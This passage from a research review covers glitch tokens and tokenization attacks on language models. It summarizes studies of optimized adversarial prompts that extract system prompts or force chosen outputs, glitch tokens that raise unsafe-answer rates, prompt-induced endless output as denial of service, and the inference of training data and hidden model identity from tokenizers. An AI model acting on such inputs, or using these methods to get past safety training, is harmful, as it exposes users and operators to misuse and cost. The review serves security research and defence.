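Geiping and colleagues also ran searches limited to part of the vocabulary, such as only Chinese characters or only symbols. They did this partly to find attacks that would look harmless to a user and partly to explore what is possible. The results help test whether attacks depend on the five recurring tokens, because those tokens all consist of Latin letters and most of the restricted sets exclude them.

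The table shows the reported success rates for attacks on Llama 2 7B. A dash marks a combination with no reported figure.

| Permitted tokens | Number | Reveal system prompt | Write a fixed series of digits | Promise a refund | End reply at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 69–73% | 100% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
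| Chinese | 700 | 63% | – | – | – |
| Single characters | 94 | – | 31% | – | 73–100% |

Most of these figures come from only one or two attack strings, so they show what the search can achieve but not how often a new search would succeed.

Even so, these results are enough to show that optimized attacks do not need glitch tokens. Attacks on system prompts worked slightly better without Latin letters than with the usual ASCII set. With only 700 Chinese tokens, the search also found a string that made the model return a chosen web address every time. Geiping and colleagues state, in the caption to their examples of attacks that end a reply, that mechanisms such as glitch tokens "are never necessary for attacks to succeed".

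The sets of non-Latin and Chinese tokens could contain other under-trained tokens, so these results rule out the five tokens but not under-trained tokens in general. The single characters are a cleaner test. They are the ordinary letters, digits and symbols on a keyboard, which a model trained on web pages and code will have seen very often. An attack that used only these 94 tokens forced the model to end its reply every time. (A long run of single-character tokens is itself unusual input, since the tokenizer would normally join many of the letters into longer tokens. But none of the tokens is under-trained.)

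Some goals were harder to achieve when the attack could use fewer tokens. The refund attack worked almost every time with ASCII tokens but only 10% of the time with non-alphabetic ones. The successful attacks were full of distorted words from the target sentence, which an attack without letters cannot include. The loss of five glitch tokens is a much less likely explanation, because the same restriction removed nearly 24,000 other tokens.

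Geiping and colleagues came closest to a proper removal test when they removed brackets, dots and programming keywords from the ASCII set for the system-prompt attack, leaving 24,021 tokens. The attack still worked but was less effective, even though the search had lost only 5.5% of its options. This supports their view that the attacks' broadest mechanism is to make the model behave as if it were completing a program. Many attacks also open a bracket or quotation mark that the model then closes in its reply, apparently treating the user's message as unfinished. This misreading resembles the one behind Claude Opus 5's invented documents, and it requires only common punctuation.

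Geiping and colleagues did not repeat this test for glitch tokens, so their recommendation to remove them is based on the frequency list, while their evidence about code comes from comparing success rates. They also conclude that free text input allows almost any output and that there may be no fundamental fix. If so, removing a few vocabulary entries could at most make some attacks harder to find.

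### Do optimized prompts use rare tokens?

The most direct later evidence comes from Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They did not study jailbreaks. They took natural prompts and used GCG to find strings that look like gibberish but make a model respond in the same way. To measure how closely the two prompts matched, they generated responses $d_1,\dots,d_n$ from the natural prompt $p^*$ and compared their probabilities under the two prompts:

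$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log P(d_i\mid p^*)-\log P(d_i\mid p)\bigr].$$

If the value is near zero, the gibberish prompt $p$ makes those responses about as likely as the natural prompt does.

They did this for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model they had trained on simple children's stories. For that model and Pythia 1.4B, they could also look up how often each token occurred in the training text. In both, the optimized prompts contained rarer tokens than the natural ones, and the tokens were more evenly distributed. On a scale where 1 means that every token appears equally often, optimized prompts scored 0.93 and natural prompts 0.80 for Pythia, compared with 0.90 and 0.71 for the story model.

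Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and therefore give a stronger signal during the search. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that GCG can pick any token in the vocabulary, and most of those tokens are rare, whereas natural text mostly repeats a few common words. The story model has 46,137 tokens, each a whole word or punctuation mark. The 500 most common would make up most of the text in children's stories, but a uniformly random choice would pick one of them only about 1% of the time. A search with no preference for rare tokens would therefore still use far more of them than a human writer does. Melamed and colleagues compared the token frequencies with those of natural prompts, but they would need to compare them with those of random tokens to test whether the search prefers rare ones.

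The story model's makers built its tokenizer from the same stories they used to train the model, so a mismatch between data sets could not have left ordinary words out of the training text. GCG still found 2,043 optimized prompts that met the standard for a close match. Some words in those prompts may have been rare enough to be under-trained, but the search did not need tokens left over from a different data set.

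Melamed and colleagues also removed each token from an optimized prompt in turn and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In one prompt for the story model, removing the final full stop had an effect of 16.23, while removing the next most influential token, "Bee", had an effect of 2.75. The most influential token was most often a punctuation mark in the base models and a noun in the instruction-tuned models. Among less influential tokens, nouns were the most common type at every rank in both kinds of model. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern.

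For the base models, this is evidence against rare tokens driving the effect, since punctuation marks are among the most common tokens. It is not conclusive, because punctuation often comes at the end of a prompt, where any token has more influence. Melamed and colleagues did not report influence by rarity, although they had measured both for two models. Plotting influence against rarity, while accounting for position, would help settle whether rare tokens contribute more than common ones.

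Their results may not apply fully to jailbreaks, because copying the effect of an ordinary prompt does not require overcoming safety training. The most influential token also mattered more in their prompts than one would expect for jailbreak suffixes from *Mask-GCG*'s figure of 83%, though the two methods measure influence differently.

### A different explanation for the odd tokens

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) gives examples of optimized tokens for Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They include Cyrillic words and word fragments, an Arabic noun, Japanese and Chinese characters, and a C# identifier. None is related in meaning to the harmful request. But the examples for Mistral and Gemma also include ordinary English words such as "process", "Disable" and "MORE". The examples don't include counts of how often the tokens occurred in training, and a token that looks odd to an English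 reader may be common in another language.

The paper explains the effect of such tokens by attention, whose weights always add up to 1. If the existing tokens have a combined unnormalized weight of $Z_{\text{orig}}$ and the attacker adds tokens with a combined weight of $Z_{\text{adv}}$, the weight $A_j$ of each existing token becomes

$$A'_j=A_j\,\frac{Z_{\text{orig}}}{Z_{\text{orig}}+Z_{\text{adv}}}.$$

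If the original total is 10 and the added tokens contribute 30, each original token keeps a quarter of its weight. An attack could use this to draw attention away from the parts of a prompt that would lead the model to refuse.

The formula doesn't include how often a token occurred in training, so any token that attracts enough attention will work, whether common or rare. Under-trained tokens might sometimes attract that much attention, and Zhang and colleagues found unusual attention patterns for glitch tokens. But nobody seems to have measured whether under-trained tokens attract more attention in optimized attacks than well-trained ones.

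### The missing experiment

No study appears to have removed under-trained tokens from the search and measured attack success again. The test would be fairly simple with an open model. A researcher would run GCG on the same requests with the full vocabulary, with the under-trained tokens banned, and with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens banned. The test could start with Land and Bartolo's list for Llama 2, then use broader lists that include milder cases. If attacks succeeded less often or needed many more steps only when the under-trained tokens were banned, that would be good evidence that these tokens help the attack.

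Common attack software already excludes part of the vocabulary for practical reasons. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), whose setup follows the widely used benchmark HarmBench, bans all non-ASCII tokens and normally discards token sequences that change when decoded to text and re-encoded. Attacks still succeed under these rules, which remove partial UTF-8 tokens and most unreachable tokens, two groups that contain many under-trained tokens. But the rules don't remove "Mediabestanden" or "oreferrer", so these results can't replace the missing test.

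The test would also need to handle tokenization carefully. A search over token IDs can place "oreferrer" after an "n", but when someone types the resulting text, the tokenizer may join the two, and the rare token disappears. Tokens can also merge where the attack meets the surrounding text, so *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, checks the whole conversation. *AdversariaLLM* reports that this and other tokenization corrections raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack algorithms and model weights. An experiment that ignored these details could easily mistake a tokenization error for an effect of glitch tokens.

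## Can glitch tokens alone make a model unsafe or break an application?

Optimized attacks usually need a model's weights and a long search, but anyone who can get text into a prompt can include a glitch token, as long as the tokenizer turns that text into the faulty token. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) sorts attacks by the access they require. It puts glitch tokens in the group that requires the least, alongside manually written jailbreak prompts. The paper gives little evidence for treating the tokens as a jailbreak, since it mentions only that they make a model's answers vary at temperature 0, which is odd behaviour but not a safety failure.

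### Who could place the token

Glitch tokens can most obviously enter the prompt through the user's message, but many applications also add web pages, search results and database records that could contain them. Verma and colleagues group attackers' goals by what they damage. Glitch tokens mainly threaten integrity (harmful or incorrect output) and availability (slow or exhausted services).

| Who places the token | Where it enters | What they could gain |
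|---|---|---|
| A user | The chat message | An answer that the model should refuse |
| The author of a web page | A page that a search tool or agent retrieves | A wrong summary, or long output at someone else's expense |
| Someone who fills in a database field | A username, product name or file name | A record that the model misreads or miscopies |

Users can exploit glitch tokens most easily, because they see each answer and can try another token. The author of a web page often doesn't know which model will read it, and a token that confuses one model may be harmless in another. Someone who fills in a database field doesn't control the characters around it, and a single space can determine whether the tokenizer produces the glitch token, as with "rawdownload". Accidents are also likely in such fields, since a customer's username can happen to produce a glitch token.

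### Two very different unsafe rates

The strongest claim about safety comes from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which Tang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2026. They report that glitch tokens "readily bypass safety mechanisms" with simple methods. The average unsafe rate across the models they evaluated was 96.36%, and it fell to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens with GlitchEdit, which changes the tokens' embeddings. They also report safety failures across model families and tokenizers, and in commercial models and moderation systems. They disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

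In October, largely the same team got a much lower figure. To test their newer repair method, GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra classified the outputs as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe with glitch tokens | Unsafe after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
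| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 6.1% |

The October test followed the August paper's approach, but its average before repair is only a quarter of the August paper's. With 3,000 requests in total, chance can explain at most a point or two of the difference.

The choice of tokens could explain much more. The October test drew them at random from every token that had failed at repetition, spelling or counting, so it included many mild cases, such as tokens whose characters the model merely miscounts. The stricter rule in *GlitchMiner* would have left a smaller and probably more disruptive set. A real attacker would use only the tokens that work best.

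The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.234$, the chance of at least one success is 74% after five attempts and 96% after twelve. The true figures would be lower because real attempts are not independent. A model will refuse some requests whatever the token. Still, a study that counts a request as unsafe when any of a dozen tokens works could report a rate far above 23.4% for the same models.

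The prompt around the token may also differ. Inserting one token into a request is a mild form of the attack, and a more elaborate prompt could itself contribute to the attack's success. The choice of models is a less likely explanation on its own, since none of the three models in October came close to 96%. The October test also cut off every output after 64 tokens, so a model that began with a long preamble might not have reached anything harmful by then, which would lower the rate.

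### What happens without the token?

A high unsafe rate says little about the effect of glitch tokens if the models would have answered the same requests without them. Tang and colleagues did not report an unsafe rate for the plain requests in the GlitchPatch test, and the 96.36% in the August paper also needs to be compared with a rate for plain requests.

GlitchPatch replaces the glitch token in a request with other tokens that spell the same string, so the text stays the same. This repair lowered the rate of unsafe output from 23.4% to 6.1%. Because only the tokenization changed, the drop is fairly good evidence that the glitch tokens themselves cause most of the unsafe output in this test.

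The 6.1% probably overstates the rate for ordinary tokens, because GlitchPatch could not repair every glitch token and the unrepaired ones stayed in the requests. For Llama, it repaired 91% of the vocabulary's glitch tokens. If the other 9% were still unsafe at the original rate of 17.3%, they would account for 1.55 of the 4.1 percentage points that remained after repair. The other 2.55 points would come from the repaired tokens, giving them an unsafe rate of about 3%. The same calculation gives about 4% for Mistral and 2% for Qwen.

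The 2.87% after repair in the August paper likewise suggests that the models refused nearly all the requests once the tokens had better embeddings. But the October test compared four repair methods, and its results give a reason for caution. One of the methods, GlitchCleaner, adds a small trained component to the model. The table shows averages for the same three models.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe rate after repair | Reduction in unsafe rate |
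|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% | 33% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% | 74% |

GlitchCleaner repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevents only about half as many unsafe outputs. This suggests that unsafe answers don't come only from the model's inability to repeat, spell or count certain tokens. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, so repairing faulty tokens may not fully explain its results.

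A study of translated requests shows how to build in a proper comparison. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 languages that have little training data, and counted a failure only if the model had responded safely to the same request in English. For glitch tokens, the equivalent measure would be

$$P(\text{unsafe with the token}\mid\text{safe without it}).$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 60 of 1,000 plain requests. When a glitch token is added to the same requests, it gives unsafe answers to 234, including 50 of the original 60. The token has then turned 184 of the 940 safe responses unsafe, a rate of 19.6%. Even this rate can be unstable, as nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated it in three ways from the same responses.

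Researchers also need to compare glitch tokens with ordinary tokens in the same position. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* found that adding one space to the end of a conversation template, the fixed text that an application puts around a user's message, reliably made open models give harmful answers. Users can't normally edit that template, but the result shows that a very common token can weaken refusals in an unusual place. The GlitchPatch test partly controls for this, because the repaired requests keep the same string in the same position.

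### Harmful help or nonsense?

To get a useful unsafe answer, an attacker needs the model to interpret the request correctly and not refuse it. If a glitch token garbles the request, the model may stop refusing only because it is now answering a different question.

The GlitchPatch test doesn't separate these two outcomes. The judge's labels matched those of two human annotators on 93% of 100 randomly chosen outputs, but this doesn't show whether the outputs would help anyone. An output of 64 tokens is only about 50 English words, which leaves little room for usable instructions. The roughly 7% disagreement between the judge and the humans also makes the 6.1% rate after repair less precise than it looks.

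Tang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues as earlier evidence that glitch tokens lead to unsafe output. But none of the five symptoms Li and colleagues identified involves helping with a harmful request.

Another experiment from October makes coherent harmful answers more plausible. For each of three models, the researchers placed each of 500 glitch tokens in a natural sentence of 40 to 60 tokens, then asked a question that depended only on the other words. The models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly, and 89.3% after GlitchPatch repaired the tokens. Glitch tokens thus seem to do little damage to a model's understanding of the surrounding text, so a model could probably still understand a harmful request that contained one.

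This doesn't explain why the model would then comply. Verma and colleagues describe a general explanation for jailbreaks, that safety training fails on inputs unlike those it covered. A glitch token would be such an input, but the unsafe rates alone can't confirm that this is why the model complies. Scoring full-length answers separately for coherence and usefulness would at least show how often the attacker gets an answer they can use.

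### Why would a glitch token work on another model?

The reported transfer across tokenizers is surprising, because another model's tokenizer will often split the same string into ordinary, harmless tokens.

A glitch-token attack may transfer to a second model because the string is a glitch token in both vocabularies, since developers build vocabularies from similar web text. Otherwise, either the string is odd enough to disturb a model even when split into ordinary tokens, or the rest of the prompt causes most of the effect. In those two cases, the attack would work on more models, but an under-trained token would not be the cause in the second model, and repairing the token in the first model would not protect the second. To check for this, researchers could record how each target model's tokenizer splits the strings that transfer.

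Glitch tokens pose a separate risk to moderation systems. Many services use a second model to screen requests before the main model answers. If a glitch token disrupts only the screening model, a harmful request can get past it, although the main model may still refuse.

### Wrong answers in ordinary use

The evidence for reliability problems is stronger than the evidence for safety failures, and no attacker is necessary. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. The icon library is the relevant answer. (Fort Awesome is the company behind Font Awesome, a widely used set of web icons, and its software packages have "fortawesome" in their names.)

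To measure such errors, the researchers drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models and used them in three practical tasks.

| Task | Correct originally | Correct after GlitchPatch repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence containing the token exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

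On average, 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task, ranging from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. If failures in the three tasks had been independent, about 91% of the tokens would have caused at least one ($1-0.437\times0.395\times0.526$). The actual share is lower because failures tend to affect the same tokens. The remaining 29.3% of tokens caused no failures in the three tasks, although they had failed at repetition, spelling or counting in the original scan.

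The test has no comparison group of ordinary tokens, so some of the failures may come from the difficulty of the tasks. Even after repair, average accuracy was 67.8%. GlitchPatch could not repair some tokens, but those are too few to explain all the remaining errors. The gain of 22.6 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the harm from the tokens than the 70.7%.

These failures matter most when an application has to use the exact string. If an agent miscopies a customer's username, it will usually get an error because no such user exists. But if the wrong name belongs to someone else, the agent may read or change that person's record. An attacker could try to cause this by choosing a username that the model reliably turns into another customer's, but none of these tests measured how often such a match is possible.

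In ordinary text, the effect is much smaller. Across ten models and four standard benchmarks, 1.9% of the questions contained a detected glitch token, and the share was 7.6% among programming problems. GlitchPatch had a replacement for at least one token in 489 of these cases, counting each model separately. Using it changed only seven results, improving five and worsening two. Models can evidently answer most questions that contain a glitch token without reading it correctly.

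### Endless output

A model that keeps writing can also harm a service. *ThinkTrap* (2025) explains that the computation needed to generate a response grows linearly with its length. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes attacks that delay the token that ends a model's reply. The extra output takes up computing power and can slow the service for other users or make it unavailable.

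A glitch token could have this effect if it started a loop. *Breaking the Loop* (2025), a study of repetitive output, counts a response as a loop only if the model keeps producing similar text until it reaches the output limit. There is little evidence that glitch tokens cause loops by that standard. The longer responses that Li and colleagues measured were wasteful but far from endless. The GlitchPatch tests provide no evidence either way because they stopped every response after 64 tokens.

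Optimized attacks have produced much longer output. The denial-of-service attack by Geiping and colleagues used a string of 64 optimized tokens to make Llama 2's average response 47 times as long as normal. Without the attack, the longest of 50 responses had 178 tokens. The researchers limited their search to tokens that are words, which doesn't exclude every under-trained token. But the attack used a long string, so it doesn't show that a single glitch token could have the same effect.

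Models also loop without any unusual input. A user who gave Kimi K2.6 basic tasks reported that it sometimes repeated an exclamation mark until it filled its context of 256,000 tokens (*Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, NVIDIA developer forum). Another user reported that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the word "are" about a thousand times while reasoning (*"are" you chewing my tokens?*, forum of the coding tool Cursor). A reply called this a known issue that had also affected DeepSeek and Codex. The GPT-6 loop report that Tang and colleagues cite could be the same kind of failure.

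The damage depends on the output limit. If normal responses average $m$ tokens and the operator caps responses at $M$, a single response can cost the operator at most about $M/m$ times the normal amount. With Llama 2's average of 128 tokens and a limit of 500, that is a factor of about four. Geiping and colleagues point out that a stricter limit would have helped against their attack. Reasoning models are more exposed because they need higher limits to fit long chains of reasoning. A loop that fills a context of 256,000 tokens produces as much output as 2,000 responses of 128 tokens.

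A customer who triggers a loop through a paid interface usually pays for the output, but someone who writes a web page can trigger one in an agent that reads the page, and whoever runs the agent then pays. Operators can defend against both with a length limit and a check for repeated text. These defenses work regardless of what started the loop, so they don't require a list of glitch tokens.

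## What do these tokens reveal about a model's training data and origin?

Tokens provide two separate kinds of evidence about training data. The vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, since only strings that are frequent in that text become tokens. How well the model handles each token reflects the text used to train the model. Developers usually keep both texts secret, but outsiders can often download the tokenizer and query the model.

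### Chinese advertising in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Tianle Cai posted a list of the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its new vocabulary. Yang (2024) reports in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (MIT Technology Review, reproduced in the AI Incident Database) that only three were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest were phrases from gambling or pornography, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". Experts in the article blame insufficient data cleaning. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

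Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, counted such tokens more systematically. They looked only at tokens of more than two Chinese characters. A panel of experts labelled those in GPT-4o's vocabulary and marked 773 as polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 with adult content. The paper gives the polluted share as 46.6% in one place and "more than 23%" for gambling and pornography in another, apparently with different totals. The counts are therefore safer to use. Using a language model trained on these labels, the researchers found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of recent Qwen models and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's.

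GPT-4's older vocabulary had none, a possible sign of cleaner data according to the paper. This is weak evidence, because that vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3 extends it by 28,000 entries, and the paper's figures imply that the larger vocabulary still has only about 104 long Chinese tokens.

The second trace is in the models' behaviour. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which splits the same phrases into shorter tokens, repeated all of them. The phrases were therefore common in the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, but the model got too little useful training on many of them. OpenAI may have removed the spam before training the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the phrases appeared in the first stage of training but not in later ones, because GPT-4o sometimes answers one spam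 phrase with another. They can't tell from their tests which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried to estimate how much spam the training data contained. BPE numbers tokens roughly from most to least frequent, so a token's number indicates roughly how often its string occurred. The researchers fitted this relationship on public text collections and applied it to token 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress. They estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new tokenizer, her name got number 181,497, close to the original 185,946.

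The 0.5% is only a rough guess about OpenAI's data. On a public web dataset where the researchers could check the answer, their method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, but the true figure was 2.14%. OpenAI's data may also have a very different mix of languages and sources, and the estimate applies to the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's.

Another of the paper's claims, that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a Chinese word for "hello", seems mistaken. The greeting is token 188,633, so the method should give the two almost equal frequencies. The paper's formula multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which explains nearly all of the difference.

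### What gpt-oss showed about GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. OpenAI describes their training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. The models' tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. GPT-5 uses the same basic vocabulary, so outsiders can use the public embeddings of gpt-oss to help choose tokens to test on GPT-5, whose weights are secret, as Finke (2025) did in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*.

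Finke first measured the length of every token's embedding and found that about 936 tokens had very short ones. Nearly all of these were reserved special tokens or single bytes, including bytes that never occur in valid text, so they were probably untrained. The Chinese spam phrases were not among them, and many of those phrases had unusually long embeddings, which Finke could not explain.

Finke then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embedding norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. All five OpenAI models recognised a phrase about watching explicit videos for free at least once.

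A correct translation is strong evidence that the token occurred in training. The model receives only the token's number, so it must have learned the meaning from text in which that token appeared.

The models could have learned these phrases without OpenAI training them on adult websites. Finke found that the recognised phrases often appear on GitHub, a site for sharing code, both in spam and in lists of words for moderation software to block. The number of GitHub search results correlated moderately with the number of correct answers (0.448, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank), but Finke notes that phrases with many results may be more common across the whole internet.

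Finke also concludes that the phrases the models failed to recognise were unlikely to have been in the training data. This is less convincing, because a model might see a phrase a few times, or only in a list, without learning what it means. The embeddings also count against this conclusion. If weight decay shrank the embeddings of untrained tokens, it should have shrunk those of the spam phrases too, unless they occurred in training. A reader of the post objected that embedding length depends on many other factors, including how the developers applied weight decay, so it can't settle the question either.

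### Was a particular website in the data?

Membership inference, a more formal version of this question, means deciding whether a given collection of text was part of the training data. Researchers have trouble testing such methods on large models because they can't afford to train one model with a given website and another without it. Tokenizers are much cheaper to build. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports building one with 200,000 tokens in less than two minutes.

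The study used about 1.7 million English web pages from 4,133 websites and built the target tokenizers from a random half of the sites. The attacker sees the finished vocabulary and tries to work out which sites were in that half. In the most accurate attack, the attacker builds 96 "shadow" tokenizers from similar text, some with the site in question and some without. The attacker ignores the tokens that appear in both groups, which are the majority. If the target shares more of the remaining tokens with the shadows that included the site than with those that didn't, the site was probably in the target's data.

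*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, by Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), explains why only rare tokens help. Suppose a string needs $\theta$ occurrences to become a token. It occurs $f$ times on the site and $B$ times in the rest of the data. The probability that it becomes a token is

$$P(B\ge\theta-f)\ \text{with the site},\qquad P(B\ge\theta)\ \text{without it}.$$

A very common word will almost certainly become a token whether or not the tokenizer's training data includes the site, so we can't infer from its presence in the vocabulary that the site was included. But if a string must occur $\theta = 1{,}000$ times to become a token, and it occurs 800 times elsewhere and 300 times on the site, it becomes a token only if the site is included.

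Their attack therefore measures the share of a site's tokens that appear in few shadow vocabularies. It compares this share with the share expected if the site had not been included, and combines several such measures into a score. It needs only 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers.

The table compares the two attacks. AUC is the probability that a site from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how many of the training-data sites each attack finds while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the others.

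| Vocabulary size | AUC, Tong and colleagues | AUC, Jain and colleagues | Sites found, Tong and colleagues | Sites found, Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

Larger vocabularies reveal more because they have room for rarer strings. Larger websites are also easier to detect in the training data. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the attack by Tong and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.882 with the largest vocabulary. Using the order in which tokens were merged gave an AUC of about 0.5, which is about chance.

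Even the best of these results would be weak evidence that a randomly chosen site was in the training data. Half the sites in the experiment were in the data, so about 97% of the newer attack's positive results at the 1% setting would be correct. If only one candidate site in a hundred had been included, about 27% would be correct.

Both studies attacked only tokenizers the researchers had built, since nobody outside the companies can check the results for commercial ones. The size of the data probably matters a lot too. Tong and colleagues detected a single document perfectly after inserting an invented string into it 40 times. But in Jain and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the tokens in a 200,000-token vocabulary occurred fewer than 256 times in the data. If a company used a thousand times as much text for the same vocabulary size, a string would need roughly a thousand times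 as many occurrences to enter the vocabulary, so 40 would be far too few. The Reddit user behind the token " davidjl" had posted far more than 40 times.

Deleting rare tokens from the finished vocabulary reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. When the largest vocabulary excluded tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, the newer attack still had an AUC of 0.768. Deletion can also leave its own trace, because text from an included site then breaks into fragments that reveal its inclusion. With the smallest vocabulary and a cutoff of 32 occurrences, the attack did better with the defence than without it (0.823 against 0.750). Deleting tokens shouldn't help an attacker, so this is probably because Jain and colleagues adjusted the attack to each defended tokenizer but used one fixed formula for the undefended ones.

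### Recognising a hidden model

Failures on particular tokens can also show which vocabulary a closed model uses. In 2024 the French company Mistral offered "medium" and "large" models without consistently saying which tokenizers they used. A leaked early version of "medium" suggested that it might be derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo asked both models to copy strings that are under-trained in Llama 2 and strings that are under-trained in Mistral's open models. "Medium" could not repeat the Llama 2 strings, and "large" failed on the Mistral ones. "Large" also occasionally produced special tokens that later appeared in the published tokenizer of another Mistral model.

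This is good evidence that "medium" used Llama 2's vocabulary, because another tokenizer would probably have split the strings into ordinary pieces that the model could copy. It is weaker evidence that Mistral started from Llama 2's weights. A company can train a new model from scratch with another model's vocabulary, so the case for shared weights depends mostly on the leak.

Hidden models have since become a more common problem. *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (Świstak, 2026), a Polish guide to recognising language models, describes developers testing new models under invented names. It also mentions news from September 2026 that some Chinese providers had secretly redirected users' requests to Anthropic's models. Asking a model what it is is not a reliable way to identify it. One Qwen model answered that it was Claude, and a single line of instructions made other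 models give a made-up name.

The guide treats token-specific errors and token counts as separate tests, and uses the token-count test on four unidentified models. This test works because providers charge by the token and report how many tokens each message used. Suppose a piece of text takes 14 tokens in one public tokenizer, 19 in another and 23 in a third. If adding it to a message raises the reported count by 19, the second tokenizer is the best match. Repeating this with several texts makes a coincidental match unlikely.

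| | Token counts | Glitch behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester observes | The number of tokens billed | Which strings the model gets wrong |
| What it can identify | The tokenizer | The tokenizer, and sometimes the model |
| When it fails | The provider reports false counts, or several models share a tokenizer | The model has few known glitch tokens, or the developer has repaired them |

A count can match the wrong company when two companies use the same tokenizer. Tong and colleagues note that the Chinese model ChatGLM uses OpenAI's. Glitch behaviour can distinguish models that share a vocabulary, because it also depends on training. In Finke's test, for example, GPT-5 recognised the name of one adult website in all four attempts, while GPT-5 mini never did. Four attempts with one token are too few to identify a model, but a consistent pattern over dozens of tokens would be much stronger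 evidence. Świstak warns that no single method gives certainty and recommends combining many tests.

### Who gains from this information?

For developers, the main harm is commercial and legal. Competitors can learn where a model came from, and people suing over training data can look for traces of their text. Tong and colleagues cite Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic as the kind of dispute where such evidence might matter. A tokenizer alone would rarely settle such a dispute, because it can show that a string was frequent in the tokenizer's data, but seldom which copy of a page the developer used or whether the model was also trained on that page.

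Tong and colleagues also describe " davidjl" as a privacy infringement. The harm seems small, since the token reveals little more than that the data included a very active public account. A token from private messages or medical records would be more serious, because its presence would show that the developer had used confidential text.

Attackers who know which tokenizer a hidden model uses can also start from published lists of that tokenizer's glitch tokens instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

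Auditors can use the same tests to check a developer's claims about its data, and customers can use them if they suspect they are not getting the model they paid for. Keeping the tokenizer secret would make both checks harder. It would also stop customers from verifying their bills, which is the reason companies commonly give for publishing tokenizers.

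## Which attacks on tokenization would survive a clean vocabulary?

If a developer removed every under-trained token from a vocabulary and trained a new model with the remaining entries, tokens like " davidjl" would no longer cause trouble. Optimized attacks would probably still work, since Geiping and colleagues succeeded with one using only 94 keyboard characters.

In *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, an overview from the security company HiddenLayer, Yeung (2026) calls the present impact of glitch tokens "often minimal" but says attackers can still use them to get a forbidden string past a blocklist, which a clean vocabulary would largely prevent. Yeung gives no measurements, and Tang and colleagues' unsafe rates suggest a larger problem. But many attacks on tokenization don't need a glitch token.

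### The same text, split differently

A tokenizer gives each text one canonical tokenization, but the same vocabulary can usually represent that text in many other ways. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps where a boundary could fall, so it has up to $2^{n-1}$ tokenizations, or up to 64 for "penguin". Models are trained on almost none of the alternatives.

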